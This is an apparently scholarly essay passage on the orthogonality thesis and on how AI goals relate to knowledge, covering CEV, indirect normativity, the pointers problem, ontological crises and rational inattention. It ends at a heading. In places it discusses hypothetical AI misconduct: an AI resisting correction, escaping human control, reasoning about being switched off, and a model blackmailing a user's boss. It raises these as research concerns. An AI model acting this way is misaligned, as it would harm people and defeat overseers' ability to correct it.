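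The helper still has to know what the instruction refers to. If a woman wrote "milk" on her shopping list without noticing a full bottle in the fridge, the helper could buy what she wrote or what she would have written after checking. The helper can't tell which one she meant by reading the list more carefully.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argues against giving an AI a list of moral principles. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, he says, so programmers who wrote down ten principles would leave out most of what people care about. An AI with such a list might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. The programmers might also get some of the ten principles wrong, and the AI would have no reason to let anyone correct the mistakes.

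### Three proposals

Yudkowsky's alternative starts from cases like that of Fred, who asks for box A because he guesses it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified by his plan once his hatred faded, his volition doesn't include killing Steve.

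Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this to everyone. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we want to be, and had grown up further together. The AI acts on these wishes where they agree. The strength and clarity of a preference matter as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky later came to doubt that these rules belonged in the first version. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should consult a programmer or shut down.

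The programmers have to supply a starting procedure for working out what people would want, which Yudkowsky calls the "initial dynamic". People's extrapolated wishes may later replace it, perhaps with something quite unlike CEV, but he accepts that the choice of initial dynamic might still affect the result. The programmers also choose whose wishes count at first. Yudkowsky would begin with the humans alive today and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees.

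Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) offers a more precise definition that needs only one person. As *Superintelligence 21* summarizes it, researchers would collect detailed data about a real human and define a virtual human as the simplest system that matches the data. The definition then gives the virtual human a lot of computing power and the ability to copy himself. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post, explains that the virtual human would spend centuries reflecting on what is good, and that the AI's utility function is whatever he finally produces.

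The AI can reason about the probable result of this simulation without running it, much as a mathematician can estimate how many primes lie below an enormous number without listing them. Christiano claimed that the proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

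Bostrom calls the general approach "indirect normativity". The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses CEV and other possible goals for an AI. One is to do whatever is morally right, which the AI would have to work out for itself. Another is to choose, from the morally permissible actions, one that humanity's extrapolated volition would favour.

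| Proposal | What the designers fix | What the agent must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Whose wishes count at first, and the procedure for extrapolating them | What those people would want, where they would agree, and whether they would replace the procedure |
| Christiano's formalization | The data about one person, the rule for modelling him, and the imagined environment | Which utility function he would eventually produce |
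| Bostrom's indirect normativity | The standard, such as moral rightness or what people would want under ideal conditions | What meets that standard |

The proposals depend on different facts. If there are no moral facts, "do what is morally right" refers to nothing. CEV is less exposed to this problem. Yudkowsky says that if some moral argument would convince every open-minded human, extrapolating their wishes would find it, though he doesn't expect such an argument to exist. Christiano's utility function depends on the result of a fixed calculation, so once the researchers have collected the data, the AI can't change the result by pressuring the real person.

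However, Christiano's proposal is precise because it settles questions that look technical but may be moral. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of whether the virtual person should feel hunger. Hungry people are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to suffer from it is also part of what lets people sympathize with one another. If the result depends heavily on such choices, the designers have written some of their own values into the goal without listing them. The post gives no evidence that the result does depend heavily on them, and a person who reflected for centuries might reach the same conclusions either way.

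### Knowing what people value and pursuing something else

With a pointer-based goal, facts about people affect how the agent ranks outcomes. The simplest such agent is a value learner whose candidate utility functions are guesses about what people value. Evidence about people changes the scores it gives to outcomes, but not the instruction to score them by what people value.

Suppose three agents have studied a town and are certain that its residents would value a park at 1 and a car park at 0. The first is a value learner of this kind and builds the park. The second has the same design but negates its scores, so it builds the car park. The third cares only about paperclips and builds a paperclip factory. None of them is mistaken about the residents. The third agent can use this knowledge to predict who will object to the factory and what would persuade them to accept it.

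The world model therefore contains a description of what people value, and a separate part of the design determines what the agent does with that description. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), an AI observes a person's behaviour and forms a representation, V′, of that person's value function. Forming V′ does not give the AI the goal of maximizing it, and the paper adds that goal as a separate assumption.

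Learning more about the residents won't lead the paperclip maker to adopt their values, unless some beliefs can motivate by themselves, as Hume's opponents hold. It also doesn't settle whether a designer should define an AI's goal by pointing at those values. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that AI should follow human preferences at all, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. A designer who wanted to exclude sadistic preferences would have to decide whether to remove them directly or to trust that sadists would lose them on reflection.

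Yudkowsky accepts that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". But a choice that the facts don't settle need not be arbitrary. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* considers a programmer who thinks that every choice of goal is equally selfish, so he might as well declare himself God-Emperor of Earth. It replies that he would be a jerk to do so, and that he can look for a less jerkish choice. This gives the programmer a reason to consult other people only if he minds being a jerk.

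### The pointers problem

Even a designer who has decided to point at what people value may find it hard to say what that refers to. Wentworth (2020) notes in *The Pointers Problem* that people mostly care about things they infer rather than directly observe, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago has had a happy life, and never find out. People can also care about the happiness of strangers they don't know exist. Their behaviour may not show that they care, because none of their choices affects those strangers.

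Suppose an AI tries to learn what someone values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. A genocide is taking place in several of these worlds, but she notices it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. She ranks the worlds with these reports low and the others high, so the AI may conclude that she wants genocides to stay out of the news.

She wants no genocide to happen, whatever the pictures show, so the AI should try to prevent genocide itself rather than her belief that one is happening. A perfect model of her judgement would not be enough for this. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) points out that an AI searching for the options such a model rates highest would find ones that look good to her but may not be good.

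Sometimes nothing in the world matches what a person cares about. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If an AI uses the person's model of the world, which contains ghosts, its predictions will be poor. If it uses its own better model, that model may contain nothing that the person's values refer to. Wentworth uses the term "the pointers problem" for the task of matching things in one model to things in the world or in another model.

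The difficulty is more serious for some things people value than for others. The concept of a tree refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict what others are like. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different world model could recognize that pattern. Much of what people care about, such as food, houses and children, seems closer to trees than to ghosts.

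Suppose a man tends his grandfather's grave because he wants his grandfather's ghost to be at peace. An AI that knows there are no ghosts could ignore this wish, keep the grave tidy anyway, or help the family remember the grandfather. This knowledge isn't enough to determine which option would best respect what the man cares about.

The AI could follow Yudkowsky's method and predict what the man would want if he stopped believing in ghosts. This seems better than letting the AI or its designers decide for him. But he might want different things depending on whether he lost the belief gradually among friends or in a single blunt conversation. The designers would then have to decide which prediction the AI should use.

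### Ontological crises

A similar problem arises within a single agent when it replaces its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model may not include atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things in a model of the world.

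Designers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives, as AIXI's reward does, because the possible percepts stay the same when the theory changes. De Blanc rejects this solution for much the same reasons that Dewey rejected reward.

He proposes translating the goal with a map, written φ, that matches each state in the new model to one state in the old model or assigns probabilities to several old states. The agent then values a new state at the average utility of the old states it maps to.

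In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. To find φ, de Blanc looks for translations in both directions between the old and new models under which the two behave similarly. If the agent translates its position into the old model, takes a step there and translates back, the result should be close to that of taking the same step in the new model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

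A computer search found several maps that no small change would improve, and de Blanc kept the best one from ten runs. This map matches the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one, and treats the new middle square as about equally likely to be either of the two old middle squares. The old goal gave a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, so after translation the agent wants to stand on the fifth square of the new corridor.

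The averaging matters more if the agent's goal was to be as far right as possible, with each step worth 1:

| Square in the new corridor | Old square it maps to | Utility translated by φ | Utility at 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The last two columns lead to different choices. Suppose the agent is on square 2 and can take a ride that has a 30% chance of ending on square 5 and otherwise ends on square 1. Staying has a utility of 1 in both columns. With φ, the ride has an expected utility of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the agent stays. At 1 per step, the ride has an expected utility of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the agent takes it. In the four-square corridor, the two rules gave every square the same utility.

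The agent's new knowledge of the corridor doesn't show which column continues its old goal. It doesn't settle the simpler case either, where De Blanc mentions that an agent whose goal was the right-hand end might, "stretching plausibility a bit", stand one square short of it because the corridor is longer than expected. That would be sensible if the designer wanted the agent to stay three steps from a heater at the left end, but if the designer wanted it to guard a door at the right end, it should stand on the fifth square. Both designers could have written the same utility function for four squares.

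De Blanc's method chooses the map that makes the models' predictions agree best, and which map does so is a matter of fact. Using that map to set the goal is a further choice, which can amount to a value judgement because it determines what the agent will pursue. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would require too much computation for large models.

AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast episode, discusses a less artificial case from physics, which is how an AI could extend the concept of mass after learning special relativity. In that theory, "mass" could mean rest mass, which doesn't depend on speed, or relativistic mass, which increases with it. Suppose an agent wants as much mass as possible and can have either 1.2 kilograms at rest or 1 kilogram circling at 60% of the speed of light. The circling kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms,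 so the agent should choose it if relativistic mass counts, and the stationary object if rest mass counts. Physicists now usually mean rest mass, but their convention doesn't show what an agent with a Newtonian goal should care about.

A translation rule can preserve one-way updating. De Blanc suggests that programmers could state the goal in one model and translate it into all the others before switching the agent on. The agent would start with a complete utility function, and evidence would change only its beliefs about which model is right.

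When new knowledge changes an agent's world model, the agent may have no usable goal until it finds a way to translate its old one, unless the programmers have supplied a rule for doing so. Jessica Taylor uses such changes as part of a wider argument against the orthogonality thesis. They do limit which goals can be combined with which world models, since a goal about ghosts has no obvious place in a world model without ghosts. But they don't favour kind goals over cruel or pointless ones. Paperclips would still be a recognizable pattern in a new theory of physics, so an agent that wanted to make them could probably keep pursuing that goal much as before.

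## How a bounded agent's goals shape what it knows

New knowledge can leave a goal with nothing to refer to, as when an agent with a goal about ghosts learns that ghosts don't exist. Goals can also affect what an agent knows, because no real agent can learn everything. Even AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, sees only the results of its own actions, so what it pursues affects what it finds out. A bounded agent, which has limited computation, memory or attention, also has to choose what to look at and remember, and it will do better if it chooses according to its goals.

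Decision theorists measure how much a fact would help an agent by its value of information:

value of information = expected utility of choosing after learning the fact − expected utility of choosing without it

Suppose a birdwatcher and an angler arrive at the same lake. Both think there is a 50% chance that an osprey is at its nest and, independently, a 50% chance that the trout are feeding. A warden has time to answer one yes-or-no question from each of them. The birdwatcher values seeing the osprey at 1, finding an empty nest at 0 and spending the afternoon in the café at 0.6. The angler values finding the trout feeding at 1, finding them idle at 0 and spending the afternoon in the café at 0.6.

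Without asking, the birdwatcher would go to the café, which has a utility of 0.6, because a trip to the nest has an expected utility of 0.5. If she asks about the osprey, she will go to the nest when the answer is yes and to the café when it is no, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The answer is therefore worth 0.2 to her. An answer about the trout is worth nothing, because she would go to the café either way.

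| | Value of asking about the osprey | Value of asking about the trout | Later probability of an osprey | Later probability of feeding trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdwatcher | 0.2 | 0 | 1 or 0 | 0.5 |
| Angler | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 or 0 |

The two visitors began with the same beliefs about the lake and both updated correctly, but they now know different things. One-way updating still holds, and so does free combination, since the formula allows an angler who knows only about the osprey. But if people choose their own questions, we should expect few such anglers.

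The same knowledge can also serve opposite goals. A third visitor is afraid of ospreys and values a walk to the nest at 1 if the bird is away and 0 if it is there. She would ask the same question as the birdwatcher, and the answer is also worth 0.2 to her.

### Paying for attention

The economist Christopher Sims developed a general theory of this kind of limit, called rational inattention. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) assumes that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telephone line that carries only so many bits per second. *Rationally inattentive control of Markov processes* (2015) calls the agents rational because they do as well as they can with the information they have, and inattentive because they can handle only a limited amount of it.

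Another version of the theory puts a price on information instead of a limit. In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (2022), the agent maximizes:

expected utility − λ × I(a; o)

Here o is the observable state of the world and a is the agent's action. Their mutual information, I(a; o), measures in bits how closely the action depends on the state. If the agent ignores the state, I(a; o) is 0. The agent gives up λ units of utility for each bit. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) interprets λ as the value of using the same attention for something else.

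Suppose the warden is away, and the birdwatcher has to search for the osprey with binoculars. Each bit of information she gathers subtracts 0.2 from her utility. A certain answer to a 50:50 question carries one bit, so making certain would subtract 0.2. It would also add 0.2, leaving her no better off. A quick look that is right 90% of the time carries only about 0.53 bits, which subtracts about 0.11. It adds 0.15, because she would then go to the nest half the time and find the bird on 90% of those trips. The quick look is her best option, with a net gain of about 0.04. Looking for the trout would not be worthwhile, even briefly.

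Economists often model people's mistakes by adding random errors to what they observe. *Rational Inattention* (Sims 2005) instead derives the form of these errors from the decision the person faces. The birdwatcher makes small errors about ospreys and large ones about trout because of what she wants. Her choices will also look partly random, since a quick look sometimes sends her to an empty nest. Matějka and McKay describe such choices by the probability that a person picks each option. Someone who saw her choose differently on two similar days might wrongly conclude that her tastes had changed.

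Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2023) point out in *Rational Inattention* that people can digest only a little of the information now available to them. What they know and act on therefore depends largely on what they choose to pay attention to.

### Models that are accurate where it matters

A limited world model requires a similar choice about what to include. Designers of reinforcement learners usually train the model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, and only then use it for planning. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent with limited capacity should learn a model suited to the planning it will do.

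Many planners estimate how good a state is by repeating a calculation known as a Bellman update:

new value of s = average of [r + γ × v(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the next step, s′ is the state that follows, v(s′) is the current estimate of that state's value, and γ is the discount for delay. The average covers the actions the policy might take and the states that might result. Grimm and colleagues call two models "value equivalent" for a given set of policies and value functions if both give the same result in every such update, even if they differ in every other way.

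Suppose a delivery robot takes a lift that opens on the east side of the third floor 70% of the time and on the west side 30% of the time. The robot delivers to a desk halfway between the two sides, so arriving on either side has a value of 5. A simple model in which the lift always opens on the east side gives the ride a value of 5, ignoring delay. The accurate model gives the same value, 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5, so the simple model's error makes no difference to deliveries.

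Now the owner gives the robot a new job, watering a plant on the west side. Arriving there is worth 10, and arriving on the east side is worth 0. The ride is worth 3 under the accurate model but 0 under the simple one, so with the simple model the robot might never take the lift.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions to the set can rule out models but never admit new ones. With enough of them, only the true model remains. In an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and known rewards, 5 policies and 20 value functions are enough, provided that none is a combination of the others. They also prove that an agent with limited capacity can miss an adequate model by trying to predict as accurately as possible. For example, a robot that can store only one more fact might store the state of the lift, which changes often, and leave out a door that is rarely locked but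 blocks every delivery when it is.

Grimm and colleagues think this principle helps explain the success of several programs, including the game-playing program MuZero. The world model in a program like this serves some goals better than others. Someone can still pair it with a new utility function, as free combination allows, but the agent may pursue the new goal badly.

### Maze obstacles that people ignore

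People also seem to simplify the world to suit their plans. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call a simplified version of a problem a "construal". In their maze experiments, they score each construal as follows:

value of a construal = utility of the resulting plan in the real maze − number of obstacles included

Each step lowers utility by 1, and so does keeping an obstacle in mind. Someone should therefore keep an obstacle in mind if overlooking it would lead them into a detour of three extra steps, which would lower utility by 3, but ignore it if it wouldn't affect their route.

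In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes on a screen. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven other obstacles. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that the best construals included. Ho and colleagues split all 84 obstacles by whether the model was likely to include them, and again by whether their awareness ratings were high or low. If the two splits were unrelated, they would match this closely less than twice in a million times.

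Awareness ratings depend on people's impressions of their own thinking, so Ho and colleagues also tested memory directly. They designed mazes in which some obstacles strongly affected the best route but lay far from it. Afterwards, 78 people saw two obstacles and chose which one had been in the maze. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, and people more often uncovered the ones the model included.

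To check whether some obstacles are just easier to notice, Ho and colleagues showed the same patterns to new participants for the same length of time, but gave them the task of catching a red dot. Another group followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. What these two groups remembered did not fully explain what the planners remembered. The people catching the red dot are most like the angler at the lake, because they saw what the planners saw but had a different goal.

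The model also held up against ten alternative explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the route or the order in which someone would search for a path. But it doesn't explain how people find a good construal. Ho and colleagues computed the best ones by planning with every possible subset of obstacles, and a maze with seven obstacles has 128 subsets. This takes far more computation than solving the maze once, and they don't claim that people do it. A person presumably has to glance at an obstacle before deciding to ignore it, so the goal can't determine everything they learn.

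### The cost of a replaceable goal

An engineer can give a classical planner a new goal by changing one line, but the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that keeping an agent's goal separate from its knowledge has a downside. His argument is about "orthogonality at runtime", a demanding form of swappability in which a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it is operating. He distinguishes this from "orthogonality in design", which means that engineers can build an agent to pursue any goal.

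An agent that must be ready for any goal has to learn facts that its present goal doesn't require. It also has to make a new plan for each new goal, because plans stored for one may be useless for another. It cannot rely on shortcuts that work for only one kind of task.

Suppose a building has 20 doors, each open or closed, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A robot whose only job depends on two of the doors can store the right action for each of their four combinations and ignore the other 18 doors. A robot that might receive any job has to keep track of all 20 doors and work out what to do each time it receives one.

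According to Millidge, this is why engineers often build agents that store action values or whole policies, as the can-collecting robot could. He points out that an agent may go further and learn only what helps it earn the reward it was trained on. It then can't recover the information it ignored, even if a new goal makes that information important. He therefore sees full separation as one end of a trade-off, with people and today's neural networks somewhere in the middle. The future may contain a few general systems or many narrow ones, depending on the steepness of the trade-off, which he doesn't measure.

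Commenters replied that the orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible, and Millidge agreed that he needed another name for his subject, such as "well factoredness". His argument is compatible with the thesis, because an agent that specializes in poisoning a lake need not take more resources to build than one that specializes in cleaning it. But if an agent has learned only what its original goal required, an engineer who wants to correct it later will have to teach it about the things it ignored as well as replace its goal.

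### Knowledge that serves many goals

Some knowledge is useful for almost any goal. An angler and a birdwatcher would both want to know whether the road home was flooded. Agents that can each achieve many different goals may therefore need to know much the same things.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. Their agent receives an instruction and chooses actions to carry it out. An instruction might be "reach the workshop, then press the red button", or it might offer a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the instruction's depth. The theorem has four conditions:

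- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the complete state, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action.
- The agent's choices are not random.
- For every instruction with a depth of up to n, where n is at least 2, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

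If these conditions hold, an observer who knows only how the agent responds to instructions can estimate the probability P of each transition from one state to another. The error is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent with δ = 0.1, which achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the formula gives these limits:

| Depth of instructions (n) | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
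|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

With a depth of 2, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. With a depth of 50, the estimate of a 50% chance is fairly accurate, but the error for a 1% chance can be larger than the chance itself. Richens and colleagues therefore note that an imperfect agent need not learn about rare events.

The proof uses instructions that offer a choice between two incompatible tasks. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. The observer tells the agent to pull it 50 times and get either at most 30 openings or more than 30, and to signal its choice with its first move. A competent agent will choose the more likely result. The observer can work out roughly how often the lever opens the door by changing the number 30 until the agent's choice changes. An agent whose choices contained no information about the lever would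 pick the less likely result too often to meet the fourth condition.

A second theorem shows that planning ahead is essential to the result. An agent that only has to reach goals with its next action doesn't need a world model, and even if it is perfect at every such goal, its behaviour may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents violated the fourth condition because they failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to carry out longer instructions.

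Savage's theorem, by contrast, derives an agent's beliefs and utilities from its preferences without showing that the beliefs are true. Richens and colleagues point out that one could assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem recovers facts about the environment, but it shows only that the agent's behaviour contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the work to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

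The theorem doesn't contradict Grimm and colleagues or Millidge, since a specialist can still be ignorant of most things. It also doesn't directly apply to an agent that wants only paperclips, because such an agent need not be good at following instructions. But making paperclips on a large scale would involve mining, transport and bargaining, so the agent would have many different instrumental goals and probably need broad knowledge. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can be used to plan well for any well-defined objective. The paperclip maker's knowledge would then be almost as useful to an agent that wanted to protect people. The more general an agent's abilities are, the less its final goal should limit what it knows.

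### Values as filters

Heylighen uses the limits of real agents to argue against the orthogonality thesis. He thinks evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because an organism's values determine which parts of the world it notices. A bat's echolocation, for example, distinguishes insects to chase from obstacles to avoid and empty space to fly through. An agent that tried to describe everything neutrally before deciding what mattered would never finish. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe.

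The birdwatcher and the maze experiments support the first part of this argument, since in both cases goals affect what people learn. But to refute the orthogonality thesis, Heylighen needs to show the opposite, that knowledge restricts an agent's goals. A doctor and a torturer both need to know where the nerves run, and this knowledge doesn't make the torturer kinder. A bounded agent needs some way to decide what is relevant, but a desire for paperclips can guide that decision just as well as a desire for people's health, though it will lead the agent to pay attention to different things.

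Heylighen also argues that an agent cannot combine flexible intelligence with one rigid goal, because it would have to evaluate too many possibilities. Chess programs are evidence against this. They pursue the single goal of winning and beat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves, because they estimate which positions are promising. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts often depend on knowledge of a particular field and don't obviously carry over to others. This is a good reason not to assume that what works in chess will work everywhere, but it doesn't show that a general agent with one goal is impossible.

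His main example is large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn facts and values from the same human writing, so he thinks their answers will tend to be both correct and morally acceptable. If someone asked such a model to design an efficient paperclip factory, he says, it would not suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

These models plausibly absorb values along with facts. But Heylighen himself calls the results "acquired preferences", and a model trained on different writing could acquire different ones. Human writing also contains many points of view. To continue a thriller, a model has to predict what both the murderer and the detective will do. A commenter on Millidge's post suggested that such models can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training text, which would include almost any goal a person might have.

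Heylighen also accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for evidence to blackmail the user's boss with. He recommends extra training to prevent this, which would hardly be needed if learning from human writing were enough to give a model good values.

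## From the models to the claim that an agent could know everything and value anything

Heylighen calls the story of the paperclip-making superintelligence highly unrealistic, because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have also argued for that separation, and one of their arguments starts from the formal models:

1. The formula for an ideal agent accepts any utility function.
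2. An agent that follows the formula is as intelligent as an agent can be.
3. Real agents can approximate the formula, whichever utility function it contains.
4. Therefore, high intelligence leaves an agent's final goal open.

### Armstrong's argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) comes close to stating these steps. He uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency at achieving goals in varied situations. He argues that someone could pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, and that AIXI is in theory the best agent at maximizing reward. Computable relatives such as AIXI-tl and Gödel machines approximate it. He writes, "These methods work for whatever reward signal plugged into them", and concludes that the thesis "seems true" for ideal agents.

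He then considers an AI whose program takes a utility function as an input. The thesis would be "trivially true" for this kind of AI, since a programmer could substitute any other function. He contrasts this input with a utility function that only describes preferences an agent already has, like the one an economist could write for the one-line umbrella program.

Armstrong had made bolder claims in a draft on an internet forum, *General purpose intelligence*:

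| Subject | Forum draft | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| What AIXI accepts | Any utility function | Any reward signal |
| Which goals this covers | Any goal, since each is equivalent to maximizing some utility function | Any measurable goal |
| The thesis for ideal agents | "Seems trivially true" | "Seems true" |
| Human-level AIs that people could build | Could have more or less any final goal | Face "extremely little constraint" on their final goals |

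The published version describes AIXI correctly, but the correct description weakens the argument. AIXI's final goal is always reward, so it shows only that a very capable agent could work at any task it is rewarded for. To show that the final goal itself can vary, Armstrong needs an agent like Dewey's or Wyeth and Hutter's, whose formulas accept almost any utility function.

Armstrong also says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Like Bostrom, he makes an exception for an agent that wants to be less intelligent. He excludes all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, as well as goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. His narrower thesis is about which agents could exist. He does not claim that someone could raise an agent's intelligence without disturbing its goal.

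### What an open choice of utility function proves

A sceptic in the comments on Yudkowsky's article complained that some arguments for orthogonality rely only on the enormous number of possible minds. Such an argument is like claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many whole numbers. The usual definition of whole numbers doesn't mention factorization, yet 60 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 and no other primes multiply to 60. A constraint can hold without appearing in the definition, and finding it may require proving a theorem.

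Yudkowsky accepts that the number of possible minds is weak evidence. The same reasoning would support minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, and those might turn out to be poor thinkers. The formulas are better evidence, because no theorem can rule out an agent that someone has fully specified. But the agents they describe have unlimited computing power. For agents that could exist, nobody has found a constraint or proved that there isn't one.

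The formula is also weak evidence about what happens to an agent's goal as it learns. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes a remark by Vassend that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utility function and keeping its probabilities fixed. The walker with the umbrella shows how this could work. When the forecaster predicts clear skies, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of dry weather by 44. Suppose the walker instead leaves the chance of rain at 0.7 and multiplies the utility of every dry-weather outcome by 44. Carrying the umbrella then scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 44 × 0.9 = 12.51, and leaving it scores 0.3 × 44 × 1 = 13.2. The walker leaves it at home, as they would have after updating the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

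The claim that an agent could know everything and still value anything assumes that any beliefs can be combined with any goals, and that new evidence changes only the agent's beliefs. Theorists build the second assumption into the model, since the arithmetic would also work if evidence changed goals. Hardly anyone would say that a weather forecast is a reason to care more about dry days, but that judgement comes from our understanding of what beliefs and desires are.

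### Whether the definition of intelligence assumes the conclusion

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis if "intelligence" means skill at reaching given goals, which they call instrumental intelligence. They object to a larger argument that combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control, and concludes that such AI could destroy humanity. They think an AI would need general intelligence to escape control. In people, general intelligence includes the ability to think about one's goals and revise them, and AIXI and similar formalisms give an agent no way to revise its reward function.

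Bostrom chose the narrower meaning because skill at prediction and planning matters most for working out what a system will do. A system could fail a philosopher's test of rationality and still be very powerful. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an agent able to build Dyson spheres (vast structures for capturing a star's energy) would be just as capable if people refused to call it intelligent.

This is a good reason to use the narrow definition, but the definition alone doesn't make the thesis true. Great skill at planning could still require certain goals, or change the goals of any agent that acquired it. We can't learn from the formula whether this happens, because the planning procedure and the utility function are separate in it by assumption.

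Müller and Cannon think that great skill at planning would lead to reflection on goals. A chess program knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and notice, for example, that people could turn it off. Human players can also step outside the game. For example, an adult may let a child win because the point is for both to enjoy themselves. Müller and Cannon imagine a much-improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. On the usual account, they say, it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They consider it arbitrary to allow the first thought and rule out the second.

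Häggström (2021) answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the program could consider both thoughts, but that considering a claim is different from accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "important" means "important for winning at Go", then the claim that other things are more important is false, and a more intelligent program would be more certain that it is false.

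"Important" might instead have an objective meaning, such as adding to the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The program could then agree that many things matter more than Go. Whether it would act on that belief depends on whether beliefs can motivate by themselves, the question in the old disagreement about Hume. Häggström leaves some questions about objective moral facts unsettled, but thinks there is still a case for taking the danger seriously.

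Müller and Cannon also overstate the thesis when they say that it denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. An agent could reflect for years and still end up with any of a wide range of goals. Reflection changes people's goals, but it doesn't lead everyone to the same ones. Armstrong lists brilliant scientists with very different ethics, from Darwin, a humanitarian, to Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with homemade bombs. This is only mild evidence about much greater intelligence, since all these people had human brains and upbringings.

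The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't look beyond paperclips and see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips. Its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some more fundamental standard, and then to pursue that.

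That reply makes it nearly true by definition that reflection doesn't change final goals. It doesn't show whether highly intelligent agents would have fixed goals or the revisable kind Lindenfors had in mind. The formula can represent both, because a utility function can stop assigning value to paperclips once the agent has found a worthier goal. But someone would have to write the standard of worthiness, just as the designer of a value learner has to write its rule for what counts as evidence.

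### From ideal agents to feasible ones

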